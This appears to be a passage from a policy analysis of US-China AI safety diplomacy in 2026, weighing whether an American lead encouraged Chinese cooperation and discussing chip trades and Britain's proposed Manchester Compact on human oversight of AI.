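In its *2028* paper, published on 14 May during the Beijing summit, Anthropic argues that a commanding American lead would make Beijing more willing to discuss safety. That week, Bessent similarly said that the United States could hold these talks because "we are in the lead". Critics such as Rendall and colleagues reply that an American bid for dominance could push a reluctant China into a serious race.

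The talks in May lend some support to Anthropic's position. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says she thinks Claude Mythos was partly responsible for the momentum behind them. Chinese officials first suspected hype, then began to worry about their own networks. The American advantage gave Beijing a reason to want rules on misuse and crisis communication.

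The September agreement is harder to interpret. It was more concrete than the May agreement, even though Kimi K3 had since made the American lead look much smaller. If Beijing negotiated only from weakness, it should have offered less. But K3 was still far behind at hacking, the ability that seems to have worried Beijing most, and diplomats often need several months to turn a general promise into a definite one.

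Mythos also gave China a reason to compete harder, as the critics would expect. Lee predicts that Beijing will pursue both guardrails and faster development of AI agents. But China's efforts to replace American chips continued both when Washington approved H200 sales and when it tightened the rules on renting. Beijing may therefore want independence whatever the United States does, which weakens the claim that American restraint would produce Chinese restraint.

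None of this tests the most important part of either argument, because the 2026 agreements required both governments to give up very little. A limit on development would require more. If both countries stopped today, China would stay about six months behind, so it would have reason to catch up before agreeing or ask for something in return. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) observes that each country sees the other as the problem.

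China's most obvious request would be for chips. Fudan University calls them the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. The United States could offer more chips in exchange for registration and inspections, which would also help count chips. But this would shorten the lead that Anthropic considers necessary for a good agreement, and Beijing would have to accept equipment it already suspects is used for spying. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, suggests in DigiChina's forum that Washington at least consider helping China use AI to protect critical infrastructure. That would be easier to agree on, although China could use the same tools for attacks.

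### Britain's Manchester Compact

The United States and China control most of the world's AI compute, so other countries have less influence over a limit. But these other countries can propose standards that neither rival wants to accept from the other. On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. According to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

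Xi's statements on human control of AI are close to Burnham's, but the Trump administration's opposition to global governance is a serious obstacle. A narrow agreement on AI incidents has the best chance, since the United States and China have already promised each other a channel for incidents. Britain could propose a common definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting one. Its AI Security Institute already tests American and Chinese models.
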